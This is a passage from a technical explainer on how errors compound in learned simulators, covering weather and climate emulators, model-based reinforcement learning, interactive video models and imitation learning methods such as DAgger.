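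A large network can avoid this problem by treating its own outputs differently from true states. Cai and Lin trained a small classifier that told the two apart with nearly 100% accuracy after a single forecast step, although the predicted fields looked realistic to experts. Lang and colleagues give their network this information directly, as an extra input that is 1 when the forecast starts from an analysis (an estimate of the current weather from observations) and 2 at every later step.

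### How squared error blurs a forecast

Training on longer rollouts blurs forecasts when the loss is squared error. For example, if a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on either town A or town B, a sharp forecast puts all the rain on the more likely town. A blurred forecast gives each town its average, 10 mm times the probability that the rain falls there.

| Probability that the storm hits A | Blurred forecast for A and B (mm) | Expected squared error, blurred | Expected squared error, sharp |
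| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 9.8 and 0.2 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 8 and 2 | 32 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 5 and 5 | 50 | 100 |

A sharp forecast that puts the rain over town A when it falls on town B is penalised twice, once for the rain it missed at B and once for the rain it predicted at A. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. At a lead time of six hours the storm's path is nearly certain, so blurring the forecast across both towns barely reduces the expected loss. By day three blurring may reduce it a lot, and a loss that covers twelve steps pushes the network towards the blurred forecast. The network then takes that forecast as its next input, even though the storm never drops 5 mm on both towns.

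Lang and colleagues show that wind fields in AIFS Single lose small-scale detail between day one and day ten, while those in the physics-based model keep it. Moldovan and colleagues found that an earlier version predicted too much light rain over Europe and too few rainfall events above 10 mm. They attribute these errors partly to smoothing and partly to the coarse grid.

Blurring is acceptable if the user wants the smallest average error, but it makes a single forecast unreliable for predicting extremes. Like excess damping, it also makes an ensemble underestimate the uncertainty.

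### Sampling one possible future

The alternative is to train the emulator to draw one plausible next state at random, then run it many times. Google DeepMind's GenCast, first released in 2023, does this with a diffusion model, which must evaluate the network many times for each six- or twelve-hour step. ECMWF instead changed the loss, and its ensemble emulator needs one evaluation per step.

The loss is a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). With two ensemble members x₁ and x₂ and an observed value y, the "fair" form of the score is

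½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

A lower score is better, and the score falls when members are close to the truth and when they differ from each other. If the storm is equally likely to hit either town and both members forecast 5 mm for town A, the score there is 5. If each member independently forecasts 0 or 10 mm with equal probability, the first part averages 5 and the second 2.5, which leaves 2.5, so the blurred forecast no longer has an advantage.

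If x₁ equals y exactly, the fair score is zero, however wrong x₂ is. Lang and colleagues therefore mix in 5% of the ordinary CRPS, which gives less credit for disagreement between members. They feed random noise into the network at each step, and in training it learns to turn that noise into realistic differences between forecasts.

Sampling has drawbacks. In the example, a single sampled storm has an expected squared error of 100, twice that of the blurred forecast, so users need an ensemble to get the lowest average error. Training also requires at least two ensemble members at a time, and took about seven days on 128 GPUs for the high-resolution version.

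Sharp forecasts revealed another way that errors accumulate. AIFS predicts a change and adds it to the current state. To move a storm, the change has to erase the storm from its old position, and any trace left behind enters the next step. In early tests, Lang and colleagues saw variability increase spuriously. To prevent this, they blurred the current state to a grid of about 300 km before adding the predicted change. Blurring removes small traces, and the network has to supply all the fine detail again at each step.

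### Operational forecasts in 2025 and 2026

AIFS Single became operational in February 2025, and the ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed in July. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that AIFS ENS scored up to 25% better than the physics-based ensemble for upper-air variables. Near the ground, it was better for temperature at all lead times and for daily rainfall in the first half of the forecast. It was worse for wind at 10 metres and for temperature around 16 km up.

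Some of the known faults grow with lead time. Lang and Magnusson report that forecasts beyond day seven sometimes show unrealistically cold air near the ground in high mountains and around the Red Sea. But the forecasts are no longer blurred, and ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that individual ensemble members vary about as much as those of the physics-based model.

On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced version 1 of both systems with version 2 and stopped running older experimental emulators such as Aurora and FourCastNet. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in wave height are about 10% lower than those of the physics-based model. The ensemble version now uses a loss that compares forecasts at several spatial scales instead of blurring the current state. AIFS Single's forecasts became somewhat less smooth and its large-scale tropical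 circulation more realistic. As expected from the double penalty, these changes did not directly improve its verification scores.

### Separating model error from chaos

Parthipan and colleagues use their KL divergence at a single lead time to separate an emulator's faults from the effects of chaos. They define error accumulation as the growth, with lead time t, of

δ(t) = E KL(p_gen(xₜ | x₀), p_true(xₜ | x₀)).

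Here p_gen is the emulator's distribution of states at time t given the starting information x₀, p_true is the true distribution given the same information, and E averages over starting states. Chaos and missing observations widen both distributions, so a perfect emulator has δ = 0 at every lead time. δ uses the reverse KL divergence, so it penalises unrealistic states most heavily.

In the linear process with learned coefficient 0.95, δ is 0.0066 nats after one step and levels off at 0.14 nats, the reverse KL between the two invariant measures. By this definition, error then stops accumulating, although the KL between whole trajectories keeps growing. This measure suits a forecaster, who cares about the state on a given day, but it misses errors in how one day's weather leads to the next.

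Nobody knows p_true for the atmosphere, so the direct model mentioned above serves as a stand-in, although it did worse than the rollouts throughout a ten-day forecast. For temperature about 1.5 km up, the measure flagged an emulator whose ensemble kept spreading while the error of the ensemble mean stayed stable. In another case it missed runaway forecasts, a failure that Parthipan and colleagues traced to the stand-in.

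### The growth of tiny errors

An emulator can have small forecast errors and still respond wrongly to a tiny change in its starting state. If the Lyapunov time is fixed, each tenfold cut in the starting error extends the forecast by the same amount. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that in the atmosphere each further cut extends the forecast by less, because small eddies change faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from features of 500 km to features of 1,000 km, and that this time halves with each halving of the scale. An error that starts at 250 km then takes six days to reach 1,000 km, and one that starts at 125 km takes seven. The total stays below eight days however small the starting scale.

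Selz and Craig tested for this behaviour in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the fast early growth of very small errors that physics-based models show. Taken at face value, this result implies that better observations could extend forecasts without limit. For errors as large as those in current analyses, Pangu-Weather agreed much better with the physics-based models, so ordinary forecast scores do not reveal the problem.

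That result concerns one deterministic emulator. Ensemble emulators such as AIFS ENS add noise at every step, so the differences between their members can match the typical forecast error even if tiny differences in the starting state grow at the wrong rate. Testing the growth itself would require two runs with the same noise and slightly different starting states.

### Keeping a climate run stable

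Small but persistent errors matter most over thousands of steps. By the geometric law, their effect levels off if the dynamics pull the state back towards normal, and keeps growing otherwise.

Nothing in the atmosphere pulls the total mass of dry air back to a normal value. An emulator that adds 0.001% of the air at every step is off by 0.04% after ten days, too little for a forecaster to notice, but after ten years it has about 15% too much air. Moldovan and colleagues prevent AIFS Single from predicting negative rainfall but do not make the model conserve mass or energy, which is reasonable for a ten-day forecast. Li, Ding and Li (2026) report in *CASEM* that the climate emulator ACE2 explicitly conserves dry-air mass and moisture. Its predecessor, ACE, ran stably for a century without those constraints.

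ACE and ACE2 also receive the sea-surface temperature and incoming sunlight at every step instead of predicting them. This prescribed forcing helps keep the rollout from drifting. Suppose the atmosphere follows x′ = 0.9x + 0.1s + noise, where s is the temperature of the sea. After 50 steps, only 0.5% of an old error in x remains, while s is correct at every step. The rollout leaves out the slow part of the climate system, where errors would last longest, but the user has to know or assume the future state of the ocean.

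### A small model that guides a large one

Li and colleagues use a second model as an anchor. Their method, cascaded emulation (CasEm), leaves a finished climate emulator f unchanged and adds a much smaller model g that predicts a few averages z of the state:

z′ = g(z, u)

x′ = C(f(x, u), z′)

Here u is the forcing, and C corrects the emulator's proposal to move its averages towards z′. The emulator's output is never an input to g, so drift in the full state cannot affect the small model.

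For climate runs, z is the amount of water in the air, averaged within each region of a 12 × 24 grid in each of eight layers. The small model consists of a linear trend, a seasonal cycle and 32 numbers that describe slow departures from them. A linear rule advances these numbers four days at a time. Li and colleagues correct Spherical DYffusion (S-DY), an emulator that draws random samples, every 12 days. Each correction removes up to half of the mismatch in each region and layer, and changes only the water.

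Li and colleagues use 11 ten-year simulations from the physics-based model FV3GFS, ten to fit the small model and one to test it. They measure the error of the ten-year mean at each place and the error of the state at each time, both relative to each variable's normal variability.

| Emulator | Error of the ten-year mean | With CasEm | Error at each time | With CasEm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
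| ACE | 0.158 | 0.053 (−66.6%) | 0.941 | 0.791 (−15.9%) |
| S-DY | 0.079 | 0.042 (−46.3%) | 0.816 | 0.793 (−2.8%) |

The correction improves the climate but cannot recover the weather, so the error at each time stays around 0.8. The correction adds less than 3% to the running time, and a ten-year ACE run still takes about 12 minutes on one GPU. The correction can also improve extremes. In one S-DY run, slow swings in summer moisture over South Asia exceeded a high threshold on 31% of days, compared with 5% in the reference simulation and 6% with CasEm.

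The chosen averages have to contain much of the emulator's error, be predictable without the full state, and lead to useful corrections elsewhere. Li and colleagues' small model worked better on a model of spreading reaction fronts when it predicted wave components up to number 16 than when it predicted them up to 32. Exact values for the additional components would have helped, but the small model could not predict them well enough.

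The benefit looks more evenly spread in the headline figures than it is. These figures compare averages over all 34 variables, so the variables with the largest errors dominate. Averaging the reductions for each variable in S-DY instead gives 8.9%, although 31 of the 34 variables improve.

The small model's forecasts also contribute less than its design suggests. When Li and colleagues replaced its changing targets with a single ten-year average for each region and layer, S-DY's error was 0.046, against 0.040 for the full method in the same test. About 85% of the gain comes from pulling the water towards a fixed, correct mean. Repeating the first year's targets removed the gain, perhaps because it imposed one year's anomalies on the other nine.

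Corrections can also increase error. When all eight layers shared one correction, the error of the ten-year mean rose to 8.6, about a hundred times that of S-DY with no correction.

### When the climate itself changes

A fixed mean is a good reference only while the climate stays the same. The simulations used to train ACE repeat the same sea-surface temperatures every year, so they have seasons but no global warming. If greenhouse gases keep rising, the atmosphere has no fixed invariant measure to return to, and the forward KL need not grow linearly.

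Suppose the linear process follows the rule x′ = 0.9x + 0.1s + noise of variance 1, where s starts at 0 and rises by 0.001 per step, and the emulator learned the rule at s = 0 without s as an input. Its prediction is then off by 0.1s at every state, which adds 0.005s² nats to the KL at each step. The total is about 1.7 nats after 1,000 steps and 13 nats after 2,000, so doubling the length of the run multiplies the KL by eight, even though the emulator is still as accurate as it was at s = 0.

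ECMWF saw a mild version of this in 2026, without any change in the weather, when it updated the physics-based system that produces the analyses (starting states) for AIFS. Clare and colleagues report that AIFS version 1's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% when it started from the new analyses. Fine-tuning on a few months of new data removed most of this increase. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* confirms that version 2 does clearly better than version 1 when both start from the new analyses. Fine-tuning of this kind isn't possible for a future climate, because there are no observations of it yet.

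Giving the emulator the forcing as an input helps, provided the training data show how the climate responds to it. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues tested this in *ACE2-SOM* (2024), which couples ACE2 to a simple ocean and trains it on simulations in which the climate had settled at several fixed levels of carbon dioxide. The emulator reproduced the patterns of warming at fixed levels, including one absent from its training data. When carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year, the emulator followed the average warming of the surface and lower atmosphere, but its stratosphere changed in unphysical jumps.

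An abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide was harder to emulate. The emulated atmosphere moved to the new climate far too quickly and violated conservation of energy. In the training simulations, high carbon dioxide always came with an ocean that had already warmed, so the emulator had no examples of how long the ocean takes to warm.

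## Simulators an agent acts in: robot dynamics and interactive video

A climate emulator runs without intervention once the user supplies a starting state and a forcing. A simulator of a robot or a video game also takes an action a at every step, so its kernel is Q̂(x′ | x, a). A policy is a rule that chooses the action from the current state. Engineers use learned simulators to compare plans or train policies, because trials on real hardware are slow and can break it.

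A fixed policy and the true kernel together form a Markov process, so the forward KL still grows at each step by the average one-step KL over the states and actions of that process. Those states depend on the policy. Suppose the truth is x′ = 0.9x + a + noise of variance 1, and the emulator has 0.95 in place of 0.9. Engineers collect data with a = 0, so the states have variance 5.26 and the forward rate is 0.0066 nats per step, as before. If the agent then adopts the policy a = 0.08x, the true coefficient becomes 0.98 and the variance rises to 25.3. The forward rate rises to 0.032 nats per step, almost five times as high, although neither kernel has changed. In the emulator the coefficient becomes 1.03, so its rollouts diverge. The policy a = −0.4x instead lowers the forward rate to 0.0017 nats per step.

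Held-out data are enough to estimate the forward KL in passive emulation, but when an agent acts in the simulator, they give the right estimate only for the policy that collected them.

### Model exploitation

The shift is worse when the agent chooses its actions by searching in the emulator. Suppose a planner scores 1,000 action sequences, 990 of which pass through familiar states. Those 990 each have a true return (total reward) of 10, and the emulator's estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 10 pass through states outside the training data, where the true return is 8 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 3.

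The best familiar sequence scores about 10.3. There is about a 92% chance that at least one unfamiliar sequence scores higher, so the planner usually picks a plan whose true value is 8. A random choice would pick an unfamiliar sequence only 1% of the time. The emulator's estimates are right on average in both groups, so the overestimate comes entirely from selecting the highest score. This effect is called model exploitation, and a more thorough search makes it worse.

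### The Lipschitz bound and when it is loose

A guarantee that covered every action sequence would limit exploitation. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for the Wasserstein distance. They assume that for every state and action, the true and learned distributions of the next state are at most Δ apart. If both processes start from the same distribution and take the same n actions, the distance between their state distributions is at most

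Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹),

where K is the smaller of the two Lipschitz constants, the true system's and the emulator's. The sum is the same geometric series as in the bound for latent models, which used only the emulator's constant. Either constant works because one can compare the two processes through a hybrid that follows one of them for n − 1 steps and the other for the last step.

The Wasserstein distance suits robot dynamics, which are often nearly deterministic. If the true system moves a known state by +1 or −1 at random and the emulator moves it by +1.01 or −1.01, the KL divergence is infinite but the Wasserstein distance is 0.01.

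Asadi and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated return. If rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step and the reward function has Lipschitz constant K_R, the error for a fixed action is at most γK_RΔ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γK)], provided γK is below 1. When K = 1, the bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)², the square of the effective horizon, because the state error grows linearly and the return sums it over time. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this horizon-squared error a major issue in model learning.

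The bound on state error is exact for some linear systems. The maps x′ = 0.9x and x′ = 0.9x + 0.05 separate by exactly the bound, because every one-step error has the same sign. The bound is loose when errors shrink or cancel. Starting from 1, the maps x′ = 0.9x and x′ = 0.95x are only 0.006 apart after 100 steps, while the bound is 0.5.

The Lipschitz bound can also grow exponentially for a stable system. Suppose a state has two variables that both halve at each step, but the second's previous value is also added to the first. Every error eventually dies out, and if each one-step error is at most Δ, the accumulated error never exceeds about 5.3Δ. But the system stretches some errors before it shrinks them, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.21 and the bound passes 200Δ by step 20.

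Δ is the largest error over all states and actions, so the bound holds for any action sequence a planner selects. However, a test set can't be used to measure Δ because it gives only an average error, and exploitation occurs where the error is far above that average.

### Stable and unstable systems

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how the error of neural emulators depends on the system. They simulated linear systems with three state variables and one action, and set all three eigenvalues (poles) to the same value ρ. For ρ well below 1, the error rose for a few steps and then levelled off, and the curves for ρ below 0.25 were nearly identical. The error grew quickly as ρ approached 1. Above 1, it diverged so fast that they could not plot it.

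Much of this error came from the actions, whose effect no network could have predicted because the experiment redrew it for every trajectory. Setting the actions to zero improved accuracy about a hundredfold. Even a perfect emulator cannot predict random disturbances, but in a stable system the resulting errors decay, as errors from any other source do. With one variable, the emulator's mean squared error levels off at 1/(1 − ρ²) times the variance of the disturbance. This factor is 1.07 for ρ = 0.25, 5.3 for 0.9 and 50 for 0.99, which fits the measured pattern.

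Lambert and colleagues also tested a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor and a robot arm reaching for a target, all in simulation. The size and shape of the error curves varied a lot between systems, and no type of network was best on all three. The researchers conclude that the system's dynamics matter more than the choice of network. This finding is hard to use to predict a new robot's error, because the eigenvalues of a complex machine's dynamics are difficult to identify.

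### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, limit compounding by keeping rollouts short. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), repeats a cycle:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store the states it visits.
2. Train an ensemble of emulators on the stored transitions.
3. Start many rollouts from stored states, and run the current policy in the emulators for k steps.
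4. Improve the policy using the generated data.

A task can therefore last 1,000 steps even though no rollout exceeds 15 steps. However, the stored states come from older policies, so a short rollout stays close to the states those policies visited. A longer rollout gets closer to the states the new policy would visit but accumulates more model error.

Janner and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on the gap between the return estimated from such rollouts and the real one. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' action probabilities, ε_m the average distance between the true and learned next-state distributions under the new policy, and r the largest possible reward. Their bound then simplifies to

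(2r / (1 − γ)) × [γᵏε_π / (1 − γ) + kε_m].

An extra step lowers the policy term by γᵏε_π and raises the model term by ε_m, so it helps only while γᵏε_π exceeds ε_m. With γ = 0.99, the best k is 69 if the model error ε_m is half the policy change ε_π, 11 if it is 90% of the policy change, and 0 if it is larger than the policy change.

Nobody knows ε_m for a new policy before running it. When Janner and colleagues replaced ε_m with a worst-case estimate, the old policy's model error plus 2ε_π, the bound was always best at k = 0, where the emulator is not used. Their case for using the emulator is therefore empirical. They found that model error rose as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data, but more slowly when the emulator had more training data.

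On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, and fixing k at 1 kept much of the benefit. The emulator was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these produced worse policies than shorter rollouts did, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without an emulator did after 3 million. The "real" environment in all these tests was itself a physics simulator.

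With short rollouts, Janner and colleagues saw little exploitation. A policy's returns in the Hopper emulator and in the environment were highly correlated, and across tasks the emulators tended to underestimate returns. Later work adapts rollout length. *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (2022) argues for changing it during training, since long rollouts speed up early learning but eventually lead to a suboptimal policy. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) estimates where the emulator is accurate and stops a rollout when it leaves that region.

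### One step many times, or many steps at once

Another way to avoid feedback is to train a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, extend their 2025 analysis of when this helps. They compare these direct predictors with a rolled-out one-step model and with a compromise, a one-step model trained on the error of the whole rollout. Their theory covers stable linear systems and very large data sets.

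If the sensors show the full state, all three methods converge to the correct predictions. The one-step model needs the least data to do so, followed by the compromise and then the direct predictors. The one-step model benefits from the Markov structure, whereas the direct predictors must learn more parameters for every extra step, from targets that contain several steps of noise. For the process x′ = cx + noise and a forecast two steps ahead, the paper's formulas give the direct predictor 1.75 times the excess error of the one-step model when c = 0.5, but only 1.06 times when c = 0.9.

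The ranking reverses when the model is misspecified because it treats partial sensor readings as the full state. In one example, both eigenvalues of a two-variable system are 0.9, and a noisy sensor reads only the first variable. The hidden variable keeps pushing the visible one in the same direction, so the best one-step fit multiplies each reading by 0.99. The table shows the fraction of the current reading that each method predicts will remain.

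| Steps ahead | One-step model, rolled out | Best direct predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

More data cannot close this gap, because both columns show the best fit with unlimited data. The compromise does at least as well as the one-step model because its multiplier is fitted to the whole horizon, but it is still limited to powers of a single multiplier. Giving the one-step model several past readings should also help, since they contain information about the hidden variable.

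Somalwar and colleagues then used the predictors to control the systems, planning 20 steps ahead. For a partly observed system with eigenvalues of 0.75, only the direct predictors led to a stable controller. That system is stable without control, so the controllers based on the other two methods destabilized it. With full observation, the one-step model gave better control than the compromise, as the theory predicts. The direct predictors also outperformed the compromise at control, even though their forecasts were less accurate, so forecast error alone does not determine how well a controller works.

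### A latent model that flies a quadrotor

*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its emulator half a second of a quadrotor's flight history. An encoder compresses this history into a latent state, and a small network steps that state forward 20 times per second. A decoder turns the latent states into corrections to the quadrotor's acceleration, and the equations of motion convert these into position and attitude.

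They measure feedback with a compounding ratio, which is the rollout error at a given step divided by the error at that step when the model receives the true history. A value of 1 means feedback adds no error. For a network that predicts the physical state directly, the ratio passed 1 after about 12 steps and reached 2.4 at step 60 (three seconds). The latent model's ratio reached about 1.4. The ratio does not measure accuracy, because a model that is equally bad from true and predicted histories scores 1.

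The latent model also feeds its output back, so it does not avoid feedback. It trained on 20-step rollouts, which can reduce compounding on its own. Most of its gain in accuracy came from the equations of motion, as the average errors of open-loop rollouts show:

| Emulator | Position error (m) | Attitude error (degrees) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts the physical state directly | 8.80 | 53.4 |
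| Latent, ordinary network as decoder | 5.56 | 40.2 |
| Latent, decoder with equations of motion | 1.43 | 4.7 |

Rao and colleagues did not test a state-space emulator with the same equations built in, so the contribution of the latent space remains uncertain.

In real flights, the controller compared 512 action sequences over 15 steps, executed the first action of the resulting plan, and then planned again from a new measurement. With the latent model, which was trained entirely in simulation, the average position error was 0.24 m on a circle and 0.45 m on the fastest course. With the state-space emulator, the errors were 0.39 m and 0.61 m, despite its large open-loop error. Frequent replanning keeps every rollout under a second, and at 15 steps the state-space emulator's compounding ratio was only slightly above 1.

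Other latent models, including V-JEPA 2 and DINO-WM, plan from camera images. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) surveys this work and cites a comparison by Terver and colleagues in which training on rollouts of only two steps worked best.

### Interactive video

An interactive video model is a learned emulator whose state is a window of recent frames and whose actions are a player's inputs. Many are diffusion models, which denoise each new chunk of frames using the earlier frames and the player's action as context. Oasis, which the company Decart released in 2024, generates a world resembling Minecraft.

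Players have no true video to compare with, so it does not matter to them if the model's video departs from what would really have happened. They notice when the picture degrades or the world contradicts itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) document both problems in *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models*. They compared the statistics of 16-frame clips from four video generators with those of real clips, and found that clips from later in a video differed more. The world can contradict itself even when every frame looks good. In Oasis, for example, a player who looks up at the sky and then down again may find a different landscape.

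Wang and colleagues analyse these failures with the forward KL between true and generated videos. As in the linear process, it is a sum over generation steps. They bound the contribution of each step by a denoising error plus a memory term,

I(new frames ; earlier frames | frames in the window),

the information about the new frames that the earlier frames contain and the window lacks. Liu and colleagues' minimum cost of adding noise to a fluid state has the same form. For example, if the landscape is one of 16 equally likely ones and the window shows only sky, the memory term is ln 16 = 2.8 nats when the camera comes back down. A player who never looks away from the landscape does not incur this cost, so here too the KL depends on the actions.

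More training data of the same kind cannot remove the memory term. Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which training examples show the past with the window, or the window with the future, but never all three together. A longer window can reduce the memory term.

For a single late clip, Wang and colleagues' bound on the KL has no memory term and grows linearly with the number of generation steps. This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the picture must keep getting worse. They leave a lower bound on error accumulation for future work. In the linear process, the KL of the whole trajectory grew without limit, while the KL of a single late state levelled off at 0.09 nats.

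They tested the role of memory in DMLab, a set of three-dimensional mazes, by checking whether a model could reproduce the colours and pictures of a place it had seen earlier. The next table gives the success rates for models that received past frames alongside the new ones.

| Past frames the model receives | Seen up to 16 frames ago | 16–48 frames ago | 48–112 frames ago |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
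| 16 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 48 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 112 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 48, compressed to the size of 8 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The models retained almost no information from beyond their window, and often lost information within it. Among the models with compressed memory, those that retained information better also lost picture quality faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that uses more information from past frames also carries over more of their errors. The comparison covers only a handful of models.

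### Noisy and self-generated frames

As of November 2026, teacher forcing is still the standard training stage for these models, according to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026). Diffusion Forcing (2024) adds noise to the real past frames. As with fluids, the noise hides small errors but also real detail, which raises the memory term.

*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a video model on its own output. During training, the model generates a whole video in chunks, conditioning each chunk on those it has already generated. The generated chunks have no true continuation, so comparing each new frame with a recorded one would make little sense. *Self Forcing* therefore uses a loss that evaluates the whole generated video.

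*Connected Self Forcing* (2026) describes one such loss, distribution matching distillation, which approximately minimises the reverse KL between the distribution of generated videos and the one learned by an existing diffusion model, the teacher. The loss therefore covers the model's own rollout, where drift occurs. But the reverse KL penalises missing variety less, so a model can score well while leaving out some plausible futures.

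Self Forcing saves memory by treating the earlier chunks as fixed inputs when it computes updates to the network. The model therefore learns only to recover from errors it has already made, as with the pushforward trick for weather emulators.

Follow-up methods include LongLive and Rolling Forcing, both published at a 2026 conference and designed to generate long videos in real time. Most such methods rely on a teacher that generates all frames of a clip together, but *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026) aims to do without one. *Trajectory Forcing* notes that videos still drift, with colours shifting and pictures blurring, even when a model trains on its own output, so the mismatch between training and generation cannot be the only cause.

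## Copying an expert: linear, quadratic and horizon-free bounds

In imitation learning, an agent learns its policy from an expert's demonstrations. For example, a recorder stores what a human driver sees and does, and a network learns to predict the driver's action from the state. This method, called behaviour cloning, is a form of teacher forcing, since every training example starts from a state that the expert reached. The rollout begins when the network starts driving and its own actions determine what it sees next.

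The expert and the learner drive the same car, so the car's randomness cancels in the likelihood ratio between their trajectories. The forward KL is therefore the sum over steps of the KL between their action distributions, averaged over the expert's states. Most imitation theory instead bounds the extra cost of letting the learner drive. Published bounds grow with the number of steps T as T², as T or not at all, depending on the assumptions about the expert, the data and the cost function.

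A policy can have low error on held-out demonstrations and still drive badly. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer et al., 2021) describes a car that learns to brake based mainly on whether it was already braking. Suppose the expert changes pedals once every 100 steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts 99% of the expert's actions correctly, but it never changes pedals when it drives.

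### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic bound for behaviour cloning. Let every step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in a state the expert visits. (Here ε is a probability, whereas in earlier cases it was a KL rate or a distance between states.)

Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is therefore still among the expert's states and errs with probability ε at each step, so the chance that it has erred by step t is at most tε. After a mistake it may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case every step from then on costs 1. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

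ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 5.05. Multiplying the error rate by the number of steps would have suggested 0.1.

The published bound is T²ε, or 10 in this example, because the error rate may vary from step to step and early mistakes can affect the most steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, recount an example whose total cost is (1 − εT)J* + T²ε, where J* is the expert's cost. A driver who takes the wrong turn at the first junction with probability 0.1 and makes no other mistakes has an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps. If every step on the wrong road costs 1 and the expert's cost is zero, the driver's expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the bound.

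Quadratic growth doesn't require a special first step. Suppose the car is either in its lane or on the verge, and each step that ends on the verge has a cost of 1. In the lane, the learner swerves onto the verge with probability 0.001 per step. The expert would steer straight back, but the demonstrations never include the verge, so the learner's behaviour there is arbitrary. The table gives the expected cost for the best and worst cases.

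| Steps | Learner always steers back at once | Learner never steers back | Bound T²ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

Both learners have the same error rate on the expert's states, so testing on held-out demonstrations cannot distinguish them. The second learner's cost grows quadratically only while Tε is well below 1. Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps raises the cost from 4.9 to 18.8. In very long runs, the car is almost certainly on the verge already, so each extra step adds about 1 to the cost, and the bound T²ε exceeds the largest possible cost, T.

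Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2.

This formula applies to a learner that should repeat a single bit T times but copies its own last output, flipping it with probability ε at each step. The output is wrong after an odd number of flips and right after an even number. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes. Accidental recovery barely reduces this number because a second flip is as rare as the first.

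### Recovery and the linear bound

The two learners in the table differ only in how they behave after a mistake. Ross and colleagues turn this observation into a linear bound by changing two assumptions. They measure the error rate ε on the states the learner itself reaches, and they let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The extra cost is then at most uTε.

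The proof compares a series of hybrid drivers. In the first, the expert drives throughout. In the next, the learner takes one step before the expert takes over, and so on until the learner drives all T steps. Each hybrid differs from the previous one by a single learner action. That action is wrong with probability ε on average, and a wrong action increases the total loss by at most u. Adding the T differences gives a bound of uTε.

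On the verge, u is 1 because the expert returns to the lane in one step, so the bound is 0.1 for 100 steps. If the verge were a cliff, even the expert could not recover, so a single mistake could add as much as T to the total loss and the bound would be quadratic again. Better training of the learner does not change u, which depends on the road and the expert.

### DAgger

The training data must include the learner's own states for ε to be small on them. One way to do this is to train a separate policy for each step. The learner drives the first k − 1 steps with the policies it already has, and the expert then demonstrates step k. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, explains that later policies can learn to recover from the mistakes of earlier ones this way. But a long drive would need thousands of policies.

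Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains a single policy:

1. Record the expert driving and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let the current policy drive, and ask the expert which action would have been right in each state it reaches. Record these answers without executing them.
3. Add them to all earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. Repeat, and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

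When the learner drifts onto the verge, the next training set includes those positions with the label "steer back". Keeping the old data prevents later policies from losing the ability to drive in the lane.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies is guaranteed to have an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy in the class over all the states collected. It can be larger than the error of behaviour cloning, because the policy has to handle the verge as well as the lane. If ε_N is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the linear part of the bound for 100 steps is 1, which is still below the 4.9 of a learner that never steers back. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out most neural networks.

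Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A linear controller steered using a 25 × 19-pixel version of the screen. With behaviour cloning, the kart fell off the track an average of 3 to 4 times per lap, according to Bagnell. More demonstrations did not help, because the expert's laps were similar and included no examples of recovery. With DAgger and one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

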